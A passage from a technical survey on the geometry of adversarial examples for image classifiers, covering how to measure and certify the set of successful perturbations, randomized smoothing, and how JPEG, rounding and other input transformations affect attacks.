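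Because a network may have no errors within the budget, Webb and colleagues also stopped whenever the estimate fell below a floor of e⁻²⁵⁰, about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and recorded zero. For an ImageNet-sized input and an L2 budget, if the error region has a flat boundary farther away than about 6% of the budget radius, the share of perturbations that cause errors is below that floor. The method would therefore return zero for an image that an attacker could cause to be misclassified with a tenth of the budget. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the distance to the nearest error may matter more when there is an effective adversary.

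*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) measures a different volume, the part of a region that lies within a set distance of a decision boundary, on either side. It estimates this volume by combining random sampling with an adversarial attack. This measure is more relevant to an attacker. In the ImageNet example with h = 0.1, almost every random point in the budget ball lies within 0.11ε of the boundary, although practically none lies beyond the boundary.

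### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Random noise can still help to locate the boundary if the noise is much larger than the attack. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The image then moves towards a flat boundary by a normally distributed amount, also with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The error rate μ under noise therefore fixes the distance d to the nearest error:

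d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an example at CIFAR-10's size of 3,072 values. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, more than 20 times as far.

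The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which neural networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then compared the predicted distance with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the prediction, but individual images can be far off. With noise of σ = 0.08, a picture of a panda was classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but an attack that could use any wrong label found an "indri" error at 0.024.

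The formula also did worse on networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The nearest errors of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were farther away than the formula predicted from the network's performance in noise. On MNIST, adversarial training improved resistance to small perturbations without improving accuracy in noise.

A weaker result holds for error regions of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The proof does not depend on the classifier, so the result also covers f(T(x)), provided the noise is added before the transformation. However, the bound applies to noisy images, and the clean image may be farther from an error.

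Ford and colleagues suggest using noise to check proposed defences. They tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, a form of rounding. Stronger attacks had already broken all of them, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

A defence that improves accuracy in noise may still fail against L∞ perturbations, because the formula gives an L2 distance. For the classifier with weights (3, 1), the earlier two-pixel blur lowers the error rate in noise with σ = 0.2 from 5.7% to 4.3%, but the smallest adversarial L∞ perturbation doesn't grow.

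### Counting independent directions

A perturbation that causes an error by a clear margin usually still does so after a tiny change in any direction, so strictly speaking, most feasible sets have all D dimensions. For a more informative number, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted how many successful perturbations at right angles to one another fit within an L2 budget (*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, 2017). Their most successful method for finding these perturbations is the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace.

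Let g be the gradient of the loss, and suppose that the model errs once the loss has risen by γ. To first order, a perturbation r raises the loss by g·r. The best perturbation of length ε points along g and raises it by ε‖g‖. The ratio

α = γ/(ε‖g‖)

is therefore the fraction of the best possible increase that an attack needs. The largest number of orthogonal perturbations that each achieve this fraction is

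k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where d is the number of input values and the brackets mean rounding down. Tramèr and colleagues print the ratio α upside down, as ε‖g‖/γ, but their lemma requires γ/(ε‖g‖), which correctly gives more directions when the budget grows.

The squared components of the gradient g along any set of orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most ‖g‖². Each of the k directions must contribute at least α²‖g‖² to this sum, so kα² cannot exceed 1. Any k within this limit can be achieved with k orthogonal directions along which g has equal components of ‖g‖/√k, because 1/√k is at least α when kα² ≤ 1.

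For a flat boundary, α equals h, the distance to the boundary as a fraction of the budget, so the measures can be compared for an ImageNet-sized input.

| h | Does the best attack fit the budget? | Upper bound on the successful share | Orthogonal successful directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | 10⁻³²⁷ | 100 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 10⁻¹³⁰⁷ | 25 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 10⁻⁵²³⁰ | 6 |
| 1.1 | No | 0 | 0 |

The number of directions falls with the square of the distance. With a transformation T in place, the relevant gradient is the one taken through T. If T halves the gradient's length and the required rise in loss stays the same, α doubles. An image with α = 0.2 then goes from 25 directions to ⌊1/0.4²⌋ = 6, although the smallest successful perturbation only doubles in length and still fits the budget. The number of directions can therefore drop sharply without any change in attack success.

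Counting in the input space has another drawback when T removes directions. Suppose T replaces every pixel in a greyscale image with the average brightness, so the classifier receives only one number. With α = 0.2, 25 orthogonal perturbations succeed, but they all change the average by the same amount and give the classifier the same image. The 25 directions in the input space therefore become one after the transformation. For a transformation that discards much of the image, the directions should be counted among its outputs.

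Tramèr and colleagues did not know in advance how much the loss had to rise, so they tried several values of γ and kept the set with the most perturbations that fooled the network. On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, they found an average of 44.28 directions for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. An average of 24.87 directions also fooled a second network. Random perturbations of length 5 in the space spanned by the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, an average of 15.18 directions fooled the first, and 2.24 also fooled the second.

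These counts are lower limits and depend heavily on the search method. On the same fully connected network, a method based on convex optimisation found 2.58 directions, while one that used a second-order approximation of the loss found a single direction.

More recently, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for the smallest successful perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image, then the smallest one at right angles to it, and so on. They found 50 such directions for each of the 100 images they tried. They stopped at 50 to limit computation, so the true number may be higher.

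On a linear classifier, moving at right angles to the gradient does not change the score, so this search would find at most one direction for each boundary. With ten classes there are nine boundaries to cross, which limits the search to nine directions, apart from effects of the pixel range. Finding 50 means that the boundaries of real networks bend enough to come close to the image in many directions that a linear approximation would rule out.

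The number of these directions that matter depends on the perturbation budget and the training. The table gives accuracy after moving inputs a given L2 distance along the closest direction and along the tenth. Without a perturbation, accuracy was 95.25% for the ordinary network and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one.

| L2 length | Ordinary, closest | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, closest | Adversarially trained, tenth |
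|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 17.26% |

At the common budget of 0.5, a perturbation along any one of the first ten directions fools the ordinary network on every image. The adversarially trained network loses about 25 points of accuracy along the closest direction and fewer than 4 along the tenth. Measuring only attack success would show the difference between the two networks but not the difference between these directions.

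Paiton and colleagues also tested 100 random mixtures of the directions for each image. The distance to the boundary mostly rose smoothly between the directions, which suggests a broad connected region of errors rather than isolated spikes. They could measure only the mixtures that stayed within the pixel range, sometimes as few as 40% of the 100.

### What if an attacker can change only some dimensions?

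A transformation that removes directions leaves the attacker with a smaller space. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much such a restriction reduces the attack's success. For each image, they picked a random subspace V of the input space X, either by choosing a random set of colour values for the attacker to change or by drawing random orthogonal directions. They then ran PGD within V and recorded whether the model erred. They repeated this for many perturbation budgets and subspace sizes, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

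Success depended on the budget and the dimension almost entirely through a single number,

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

for budgets in an Lp norm with p greater than 1. When they plotted success against this number, the curves for different subspace sizes nearly coincided. Their success rates include images that the network got wrong without any perturbation, so for the ImageNet network, with a clean accuracy of about 73%, the curves start at roughly 27%.

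The rule follows from the linear classifier of the previous section. If an attacker can change only d of n values, only the corresponding d weights matter, so the size of the smallest successful perturbation is the margin divided by the q-norm of those weights. If the d values are chosen at random, their weights contribute on average a fraction d/n of the sum of |wᵢ|^q. Taking the qth root gives a norm of about (d/n)^(1/q) times the original, so the attacker needs a budget about (n/d)^(1/q) times as large.

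Suppose an attacker keeps a random 10% of the values. Under an L∞ budget, q is 1 and the attack needs ten times the budget, because the attacker cannot transfer unused change from one value to another. A budget of 8/255 is then roughly equivalent to 0.8/255 over the whole image. Under an L2 budget, q is 2 and the factor is √10, or about 3.2, because the attacker can put the whole budget into the remaining values. A budget of 0.5 is then equivalent to about 0.16 over the whole image.

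For an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the sizes of the changes, q is infinite and the formula predicts that dimension makes no difference. The best attack then changes only the value with the largest weight, and a random tenth of the values usually doesn't include that one. The averaging argument therefore no longer applies, and Godfrey and colleagues found that the rule holds only in part.

Real filters don't choose directions at random, which limits how well the rule applies to them. The earlier filter that averages a pair of pixels keeps one direction out of two. For a random direction, the rule predicts that the smallest L2 perturbation grows by 41%. With the margin held fixed, it grows by only 12% for the classifier with weights (3, 1). For the classifier with weights (1, −1), no perturbation works, because the filter removes the only direction that affects its score. Godfrey and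 colleagues note that an attacker can probably do better in some subspaces than in random ones. A designer therefore needs to know how sensitive the classifier is to the retained directions, which can't be determined from their number alone.

### Estimating dimension from samples

Another approach infers dimension from how data points spread out. If doubling the radius around a point quadruples the number of neighbours, the points locally fill a plane. If it multiplies the number by eight, they fill a three-dimensional space. Local intrinsic dimensionality extends this idea to small neighbourhoods, where it need not be a whole number. With distances r₁ to r_k to the k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

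−[(1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]⁻¹.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, expected adversarial examples to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality than normal images, because perturbations can use every input dimension while natural images vary in far fewer ways. They estimated this dimensionality at each layer of a network, typically from the 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 normal images, and trained a detector on the results. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 98.94% against the strongest attack they considered and 82.38% against a simple one-step attack, where 50% means guessing. An attack designed to keep the estimate low failed at least 95.7% of the time.

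Athalye, Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector later in 2018. Ma and colleagues had used attacks with their default settings and left more confident adversarial examples, which go further into the wrong class, for later study. They also acknowledge that the estimate is unstable on batches as small as 100. More fundamentally, the estimate doesn't give the dimension of the region in which the attack works, because the neighbours it uses are normal images and not other successful perturbations. It describes how the dataset is distributed around the perturbed image.

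The largest recent estimates are for whole class regions. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise images and adjusted each one until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They then measured how evenly the resulting images varied across directions using the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and D if it is equal in all D directions.

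The estimated dimension of a class region was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ImageNet network. For natural images of a single class, the estimate was only about 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional class regions, down to about 250 for the most robust CIFAR-10 models. A second estimate, based on nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but this is only a lower limit because the method needs an enormous number of samples in high dimensions.

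Salvatore and colleagues argue that a class region filling nearly every dimension comes close to every image, which makes small attacks possible. The correlation fits that explanation, but these regions aren't limited by a perturbation budget and cover the whole pixel range, so their dimension isn't that of the feasible set. A fixed transformation T also weakens the link between dimension and distance, because class regions, like the feasible set, stretch along any direction that T removes. A filter that discards most of an image can therefore give the defended system very high-dimensional class regions while leaving an attacker fewer useful changes. Salvatore and colleagues note that dimension alone doesn't determine a point's distance from a region. For a defended system, it may not even indicate which of two filters is harder to attack.

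## When can the set be proved empty?

A certificate is a proof that some region of perturbations contains no members of the feasible set. It bounds the set from outside, whereas an attack bounds it from inside by finding members. If the certified region covers the whole budget, the set is empty. The share of test images with certificates that cover the whole budget is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound.

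*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact from conservative certification methods. Exact methods either find a successful perturbation or prove that none exists, but by 2019 nobody had scaled them beyond networks of about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods either prove that no successful perturbation exists or give no answer, so an image without a certificate may still be safe.

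### Passing a certificate through a linear filter

Many certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant K for a function f, which means that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Kr. If the sign of f(x) decides between two classes, the predicted class can't change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds image classifiers with K = 1 mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve length.

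Suppose a proof of this kind shows that f is correct for every image within L2 distance 0.5 of T(x), where T is a linear filter. Since T(x + δ) = T(x) + Tδ, every δ with ‖Tδ‖₂ ≤ 0.5 is safe. These perturbations form an ellipsoid, which for a symmetric filter extends 0.5/g along a pattern with gain g.

The earlier two-pixel blur preserves equal changes to the two pixels and halves opposite changes. The safe region is therefore an ellipse that reaches 0.5 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), with twice the area of the original disc. This ellipse doesn't contain every perturbation within an L2 budget of 0.6, so it doesn't prove the feasible set empty, but any perturbation in the set must point within about 40° of uniform brightening or darkening.

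The earlier Gaussian blur reduces the amplitude of one-pixel stripes to 1.4% of its original value, so its ellipsoid extends about 35 in that direction. On a CIFAR-10 image, a striped perturbation with that L2 norm changes every value by more than 0.6 of the full pixel range.

Both blurs pass uniform changes with gain 1, so they don't widen the ellipsoid in that direction, and the largest ball inside either ellipsoid still has radius 0.5. The usual bound for composed functions, Lip(f∘T) ≤ Lip(f) · Lip(T), certifies only this ball. For an ordinary L2 budget, these blurs therefore help only if the certified radius is larger around T(x) than around x.

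If T removes a direction, the safe region extends along that direction to the limits of the pixel range. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) uses this to certify a classifier that keeps only the leading principal components of each image. If the classifier is certified within radius R in the space of those components, every perturbation whose projection onto that space has length at most R is safe.

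On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, Pfrommer and colleagues certified regions with volumes many orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. Volume alone is weak evidence of protection against an attacker, but they also showed that perturbations along the removed directions fool classifiers that lack the projection, and their certificate rules out those attacks.

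### Why rounding breaks the Lipschitz argument

As in the earlier rounding example, a small input change that crosses a cell boundary changes the output by a full step. The closer the input starts to the boundary, the smaller that change can be, so the ratio of output change to input change has no upper limit. T therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the combination rule gives a certified radius of zero, however robust the network is.

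One can try to repair the argument by allowing for the rounding error. With a step s and d values, rounding changes each value by at most s/2, so

‖T(x + δ) − T(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ + s√d.

The network's certificate must then cover the extra s√d, which is about 1.79 for a CIFAR-10 image with 32 possible values per colour channel. This is far too large, since the largest radius at which Hu and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10 is 108/255, or about 0.42.

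Rounding helps a proof in one way, by limiting an attacker to finitely many outputs. If there are few enough, one can check them all.

### Checking every rounded image

Suppose T turns each pixel of a greyscale image black or white at a threshold of 0.5, and the attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1. A pixel at 0.3 can rise only to 0.4, so it always becomes black. Only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can flip.

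If there are 12 such pixels, T can produce 2¹² = 4,096 images. If f classifies all of them correctly, the feasible set is empty. If it misclassifies one, the flips that produce that image give a successful perturbation, because an L∞ budget lets every pixel change independently. The check is exact and works for any f. With 80 pixels, there are about 10²⁴ images, and checking a billion per second would take 38 million years.

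Chen and colleagues apply this check to pixel discretisation, which replaces every pixel with the nearest colour in a fixed palette. A perturbation can move a pixel at most ε closer to one colour and ε farther from another, so the only possible replacements are colours at most 2ε farther from the original pixel than its nearest colour. To certify an input, they list these colours for every pixel and test f on every combination. For colour images, the list may include colours that no permitted change can reach, which makes the check conservative.

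The palette is chosen from the training images by repeatedly taking the most common pixel value and discarding all values close to it. A two-colour palette was tested on 10,000 MNIST digits, with an adversarially trained classifier.

| L∞ budget (range 0–1) | Certified | Check found an error | Too many outputs to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
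| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.1, the certified share was higher than the best earlier result cited by Chen and colleagues, 94.18%, which came from a more complicated method. The certificate becomes much weaker at larger budgets because the number of outputs exceeds the computational limit, which they set between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰. At 0.3, accuracy was still 97.24% under an attack that accounted for the discretisation, so robust accuracy at that budget could be anywhere from about 4% to 97%.

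### Why discretisation suits digits better than photographs

Chen and colleagues explain the good results on MNIST with an idealised model in which every pixel is one of a few true colours plus noise. Let Γ be the smallest distance between two true colours. Suppose the noise is at most Γ/8 and the palette matches each true colour to within ν, where ν is less than Γ/16. An attacker with a budget of 5ν then can't change the colour assigned to any pixel, because the noise, attack and palette error add up to less than Γ/2. With discretisation, the classifier therefore has to tolerate only the palette error ν to withstand an attack five times as large.

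MNIST comes close to this model, since most of its pixels are almost black or almost white. In the median digit, the attacker could flip 47 of the 784 pixels. Chen and colleagues report about 47 possible outputs, but their formula gives 2⁴⁷.

Photographs have no such gaps between colours. CIFAR-10's training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, and more than 1.5 million training pixels lie within 8 levels of the most crowded one. The next table shows how palettes chosen from the data affected normally trained classifiers that had not been retrained on discretised images.

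| Dataset | L∞ budget | Colours in palette | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 of the range | 2 | 99.17% → 98.81% | 0% → 75.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 of the range | 2 | 91.18% → 77.18% | 0% → 38.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 300 | 95.01% → 91.30% | 4.20% → 7.60% |
| ImageNet | 1 level | 300 | 94.50% → 89.30% | 27.50% → 34.80% |

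The ImageNet attack took only one step, so those accuracies are probably too high. Combining discretisation with adversarial training didn't help much either. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, the 300-colour palette raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 45.50% to 46.90%.

A one-pixel example from Chen and colleagues shows why a better palette may not exist. The pixel's range is divided into m narrow bands that alternate between two classes. If the palette has far fewer than m colours, bands from both classes share a colour, and the classifier can't tell them apart. A palette of about m colours avoids this, but then a small perturbation is enough to reach the next colour and the other class. Chen and colleagues argue that normally trained networks have similarly fragmented decision regions.

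### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs neither a continuous T nor a small number of outputs. It classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the top class has probability p_A and the next has p_B, the answer can't change within L2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

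For example, σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01 give a radius of 1.16.

The proof uses the worst-case classifier, which for two classes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. When the image moves by δ, this classifier's probability of choosing the top class falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which remains above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least this probability. The earlier formula for estimating the distance to an error from noise assumed a flat boundary. The same expression is a guarantee here because the flat boundary is the worst case.

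The theorem holds for any classifier, including one that contains rounding, JPEG or any other fixed step, provided the noise is added before that step. However, the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The original system f(T(x)) may still have a nonempty feasible set for the same image and budget.

In practice, sampling gives only estimates of the probabilities, so the radius uses a lower confidence bound for p_A and an upper one for p_B, as *Position* (2025) sets out. This limits the radius even when every sample agrees. With 100,000 unanimous samples and a 0.1% risk of error, the lower bound on p_A is 0.99993, so the certified radius is at most 3.8σ.

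On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the model. This approximation probably wouldn't work with a rounding step, because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere.

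Lipschitz certificates involve no sampling, so they carry no risk of an unlucky estimate, but they certify fewer images. Hu and colleagues certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1 with a 2-billion-parameter network, and 41.2% at radius 36/255 with a separately trained network of the same size.

These radii are small compared with common L∞ budgets. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 6.1. An L2 certificate of radius 1 guarantees safety only for L∞ budgets up to about two-thirds of 1/255.

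A rounding step can also strengthen a certificate for a noisy system. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, add Gaussian noise to each pixel and then replace it with the nearest of several cluster centres. Their proof uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares the processed versions of the clean image and the attacked image. The majority vote remains correct, given enough samples, if this divergence is below half the squared margin, where the margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. (Zhang and Liang print the final inequality the wrong way round, but their derivation gives this condition.)

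With noise alone, the bound on the divergence for an MNIST digit at a budget of 0.1 is 3.92/σ². Even with a perfect margin of 1, proving the set empty would then require noise with a standard deviation above 2.8 times the full pixel range. Discretisation lowers the bound because a pixel near a cluster centre almost always maps to that centre, with or without the perturbation.

### Approximating the preimage

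One can also try to map the region of inputs that f classifies correctly, instead of certifying a ball. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing this region, called a preimage, exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore approximate it. An inner approximation contains only inputs that f certainly classifies correctly, while an outer approximation contains every correctly classified input and perhaps some others. If the inner approximation covers the whole perturbation budget, the feasible set is empty.

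In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) compute both kinds for networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

1. Enclose each unit between two straight lines. If its input can lie anywhere from −1 to 3, the upper line runs from 0 to 3. At an input of zero, this line gives 0.75, although the true output is 0.
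2. Combine the lines into linear lower and upper bounds for the whole network. The inputs for which the lower bound already guarantees the correct answer form the inner approximation.
3. Choose a unit and split the problem into two cases, one with a negative input and one with a positive input. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds usually become tighter.
4. Repeat, starting each time with the part where the approximation is worst.

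The method can stop at any time and still return a valid approximation, although it estimates volumes by random sampling.

Björklund and colleagues tested the method on 32-by-32-pixel images in which an attacker could freely change a rectangular patch of between 3×3 and 6×6 pixels. They allowed ten minutes per case and aimed to cover 90% of the correct region's volume. For traffic signs, the method reached that target in 85% of cases with a small fully connected network and in 70% with a small convolutional one, compared with 50% and 36%, respectively, for its predecessor.

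Reaching 90% doesn't prove the feasible set empty, because errors may lie in the uncovered part, and an attacker needs only one.

Bounds of this kind could nevertheless help with the 80 uncertain pixels in the black-and-white example. A verifier could let each of these pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and try to prove f correct throughout the resulting box, instead of checking 2⁸⁰ images. The box contains every possible output of T and has 80 free values, fewer than the 108 in a 6×6 colour patch. A failed proof would be inconclusive, since f might err only on images with grey pixels, which T never produces.

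### Can any of these methods handle JPEG?

A linear filter is easy to include in a verifier because it is another layer of fixed weights, but rounding is harder. The verifier can enclose the rounded value between the lines z − s/2 and z + s/2 and split cases at the cell boundaries. It can also describe rounding exactly with a whole-number unknown k, since z rounds to ks when |z/s − k| ≤ 1/2, apart from ties. *QVIP* (2022) uses integer linear programming, which handles such unknowns, to verify quantised networks. These networks round inside the model, whereas JPEG rounds before it.

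A 32-by-32 colour image with subsampled colour has 1,536 JPEG coefficients, so the exact description would need up to 1,536 whole-number unknowns in addition to the network. Small budgets would fix some of these unknowns, such as the coefficient of the finest pattern in the earlier quality-50 example.

Nobody appears to have published a certificate for an ordinary classifier behind a fixed JPEG step. Randomised smoothing works with a JPEG step without modification, but it certifies only the classifier's majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

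Verification is difficult even without JPEG. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call it an open problem. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, also combines linear bounds with case splitting.

The competition's earlier rules accepted claimed errors even if the perturbation slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a network safe while another received credit for an "error" just outside the permitted region. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the limits exactly, but small differences in computer arithmetic can still change the result near a decision boundary. Rounding would magnify these differences. If one program computes a coefficient as 24.999999 and another as 25, rounding to the nearest ten can give 20 and 30, so a proof for one JPEG encoder or decoder may not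 hold for another.

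## Do perturbations made without regard to the transformation survive it?

Most early tests of input transformations used unaware attacks, which were built against the classifier f alone. Many of the resulting perturbations stopped working once the defender applied T. Those that survived tended to be large or to change broad areas of the image instead of fine detail.

### Early tests on ImageNet

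In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) reasoned that because image datasets consist almost entirely of JPEG files, an adversarial perturbation probably moves a picture away from the images that JPEG can produce, and compressing it again might move it back. They attacked OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. They then compressed the results at JPEG quality 75.

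| L∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | After JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

Accuracy without an attack was 58%. JPEG therefore recovered 25 of the 35 percentage points lost at the smallest budget, but only 8 of the 49 lost at the largest. On unattacked images, JPEG lowered the network's average confidence in its top answer.

Dziugaite and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether any disturbance of the same size would restore accuracy. They took the changes that JPEG had made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the image. At 1/255, accuracy fell from 23% to 7%, so the recovery depended on where and in which direction JPEG changed the image.

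Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean ImageNet images correctly:

- JPEG at quality 75.
- Rounding to 3 bits, or eight values per colour channel.
- Cropping and rescaling, with predictions averaged over 30 random crops.
- Total variance minimisation, which keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them.
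- Image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

The attacks were FGSM, an iterated version of it, and two that look for perturbations with a small L2 norm, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Without a transformation, FGSM succeeded on 80–90% of images and the other attacks on nearly all of them. Averaging over crops brought accuracy back to 40–60%, and total variance minimisation and quilting to 30–40%. Quilting also severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

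Retraining the network on transformed images reduced this loss of clean accuracy, which was then about 70% with quilting, 66% with total variance minimisation and 65% with cropping. The next table gives the retrained network's accuracy when images are quilted before it classifies them, for perturbations with an L2 norm about 6% of the image's. The attacker ignored the quilting in both columns, but used a different network in each.

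| Attack | Made against the original network | Made against the retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 69.66% |
| FGSM | 65.45% | 39.55% |
| Iterated FGSM | 65.59% | 33.22% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 34.54% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.11% | 30.51% |

Much of the apparent protection in the first column came from the attacker using the wrong network. JPEG and 3-bit rounding were weak defences once the attacker had the retrained network.

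Aydemir, Temizel and Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared JPEG with JPEG2000, which applies a wavelet transform to the whole image instead of a cosine transform to 8×8 blocks. They attacked the Inception v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet images with FGSM and with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps. The table gives accuracy at the strongest compression their software allowed.

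| Attack and budget in levels | No compression | JPEG | JPEG2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 | 22.1% | 47.5% | 63.4% |
| FGSM, 10 | 24.4% | 40.0% | 52.3% |
| FGSM, 20 | 26.6% | 37.8% | 42.8% |
| BIM, 15 | 1.6% | 22.9% | 51.1% |

This comparison favours JPEG2000 because it could shrink the files to about 5 KB, while JPEG's smallest files were 9 to 11.5 KB. When both methods distorted the image equally, JPEG2000 did better in nine of sixteen comparisons, JPEG did better in six, and they tied in one. Aydemir and colleagues don't report accuracy on compressed clean images, so we don't know how much such strong compression reduces it.

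The first column also suggests that FGSM searches poorly, because accuracy rose as the budget grew from 5 to 20 levels. FGSM tries only one perturbation at each budget, and a longer step in the same direction can fail to cause an error that a shorter one would cause.

### Why larger perturbations survive more often

The early results on JPEG are consistent with how it rounds. At quality 75, the rounding steps for brightness range from 8 for the flat pattern to about 50 for the finest. As noted earlier, moving every brightness value up or down by ε shifts a typical coefficient by about ε. When ε is 1 level, the shift is a small fraction of the step, and rounding usually cancels it. When ε is 10 levels, the shift is more than a full step for the flat pattern but only a fifth of a step for the finest. Photographs contain little fine detail, so their finest coefficients mostly lie near zero,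 in the middle of a rounding cell, and must move by about 25 to leave it. A large perturbation therefore loses much of its fine detail but keeps more of its coarse part.

The amount of compression needed also grows with the strength of the attack. Compression that reproduces the attacked image accurately also reproduces the perturbation. Aydemir and colleagues found that, against BIM with a budget of 15 levels, JPEG raised accuracy only to 3.1% when compression introduced a root-mean-square error of about 7 levels, but to 45.2% when the error was about 14 levels.

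The other advantage of a large perturbation is that it can go well past the decision boundary. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just beyond the boundary, so almost any weakening makes that change fail. In the earlier two-pixel blur example, for the classifier with weights (3, 1) and a margin of 1, the smallest L2 perturbation that succeeds without the blur is (−0.3, −0.1), with length 0.316. After the blur, it lowers the score by only 0.9 and fails, but making it about 11% longer lets it succeed again. A test that used only the shortest perturbations would find that none survived this blur, even though the blur barely protects the classifier.

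Large perturbations can survive transformations much harsher than a blur. Dziugaite and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who printed adversarial images on paper and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction of the photographs still fooled the classifier.

### Are adversarial perturbations mainly high-frequency?

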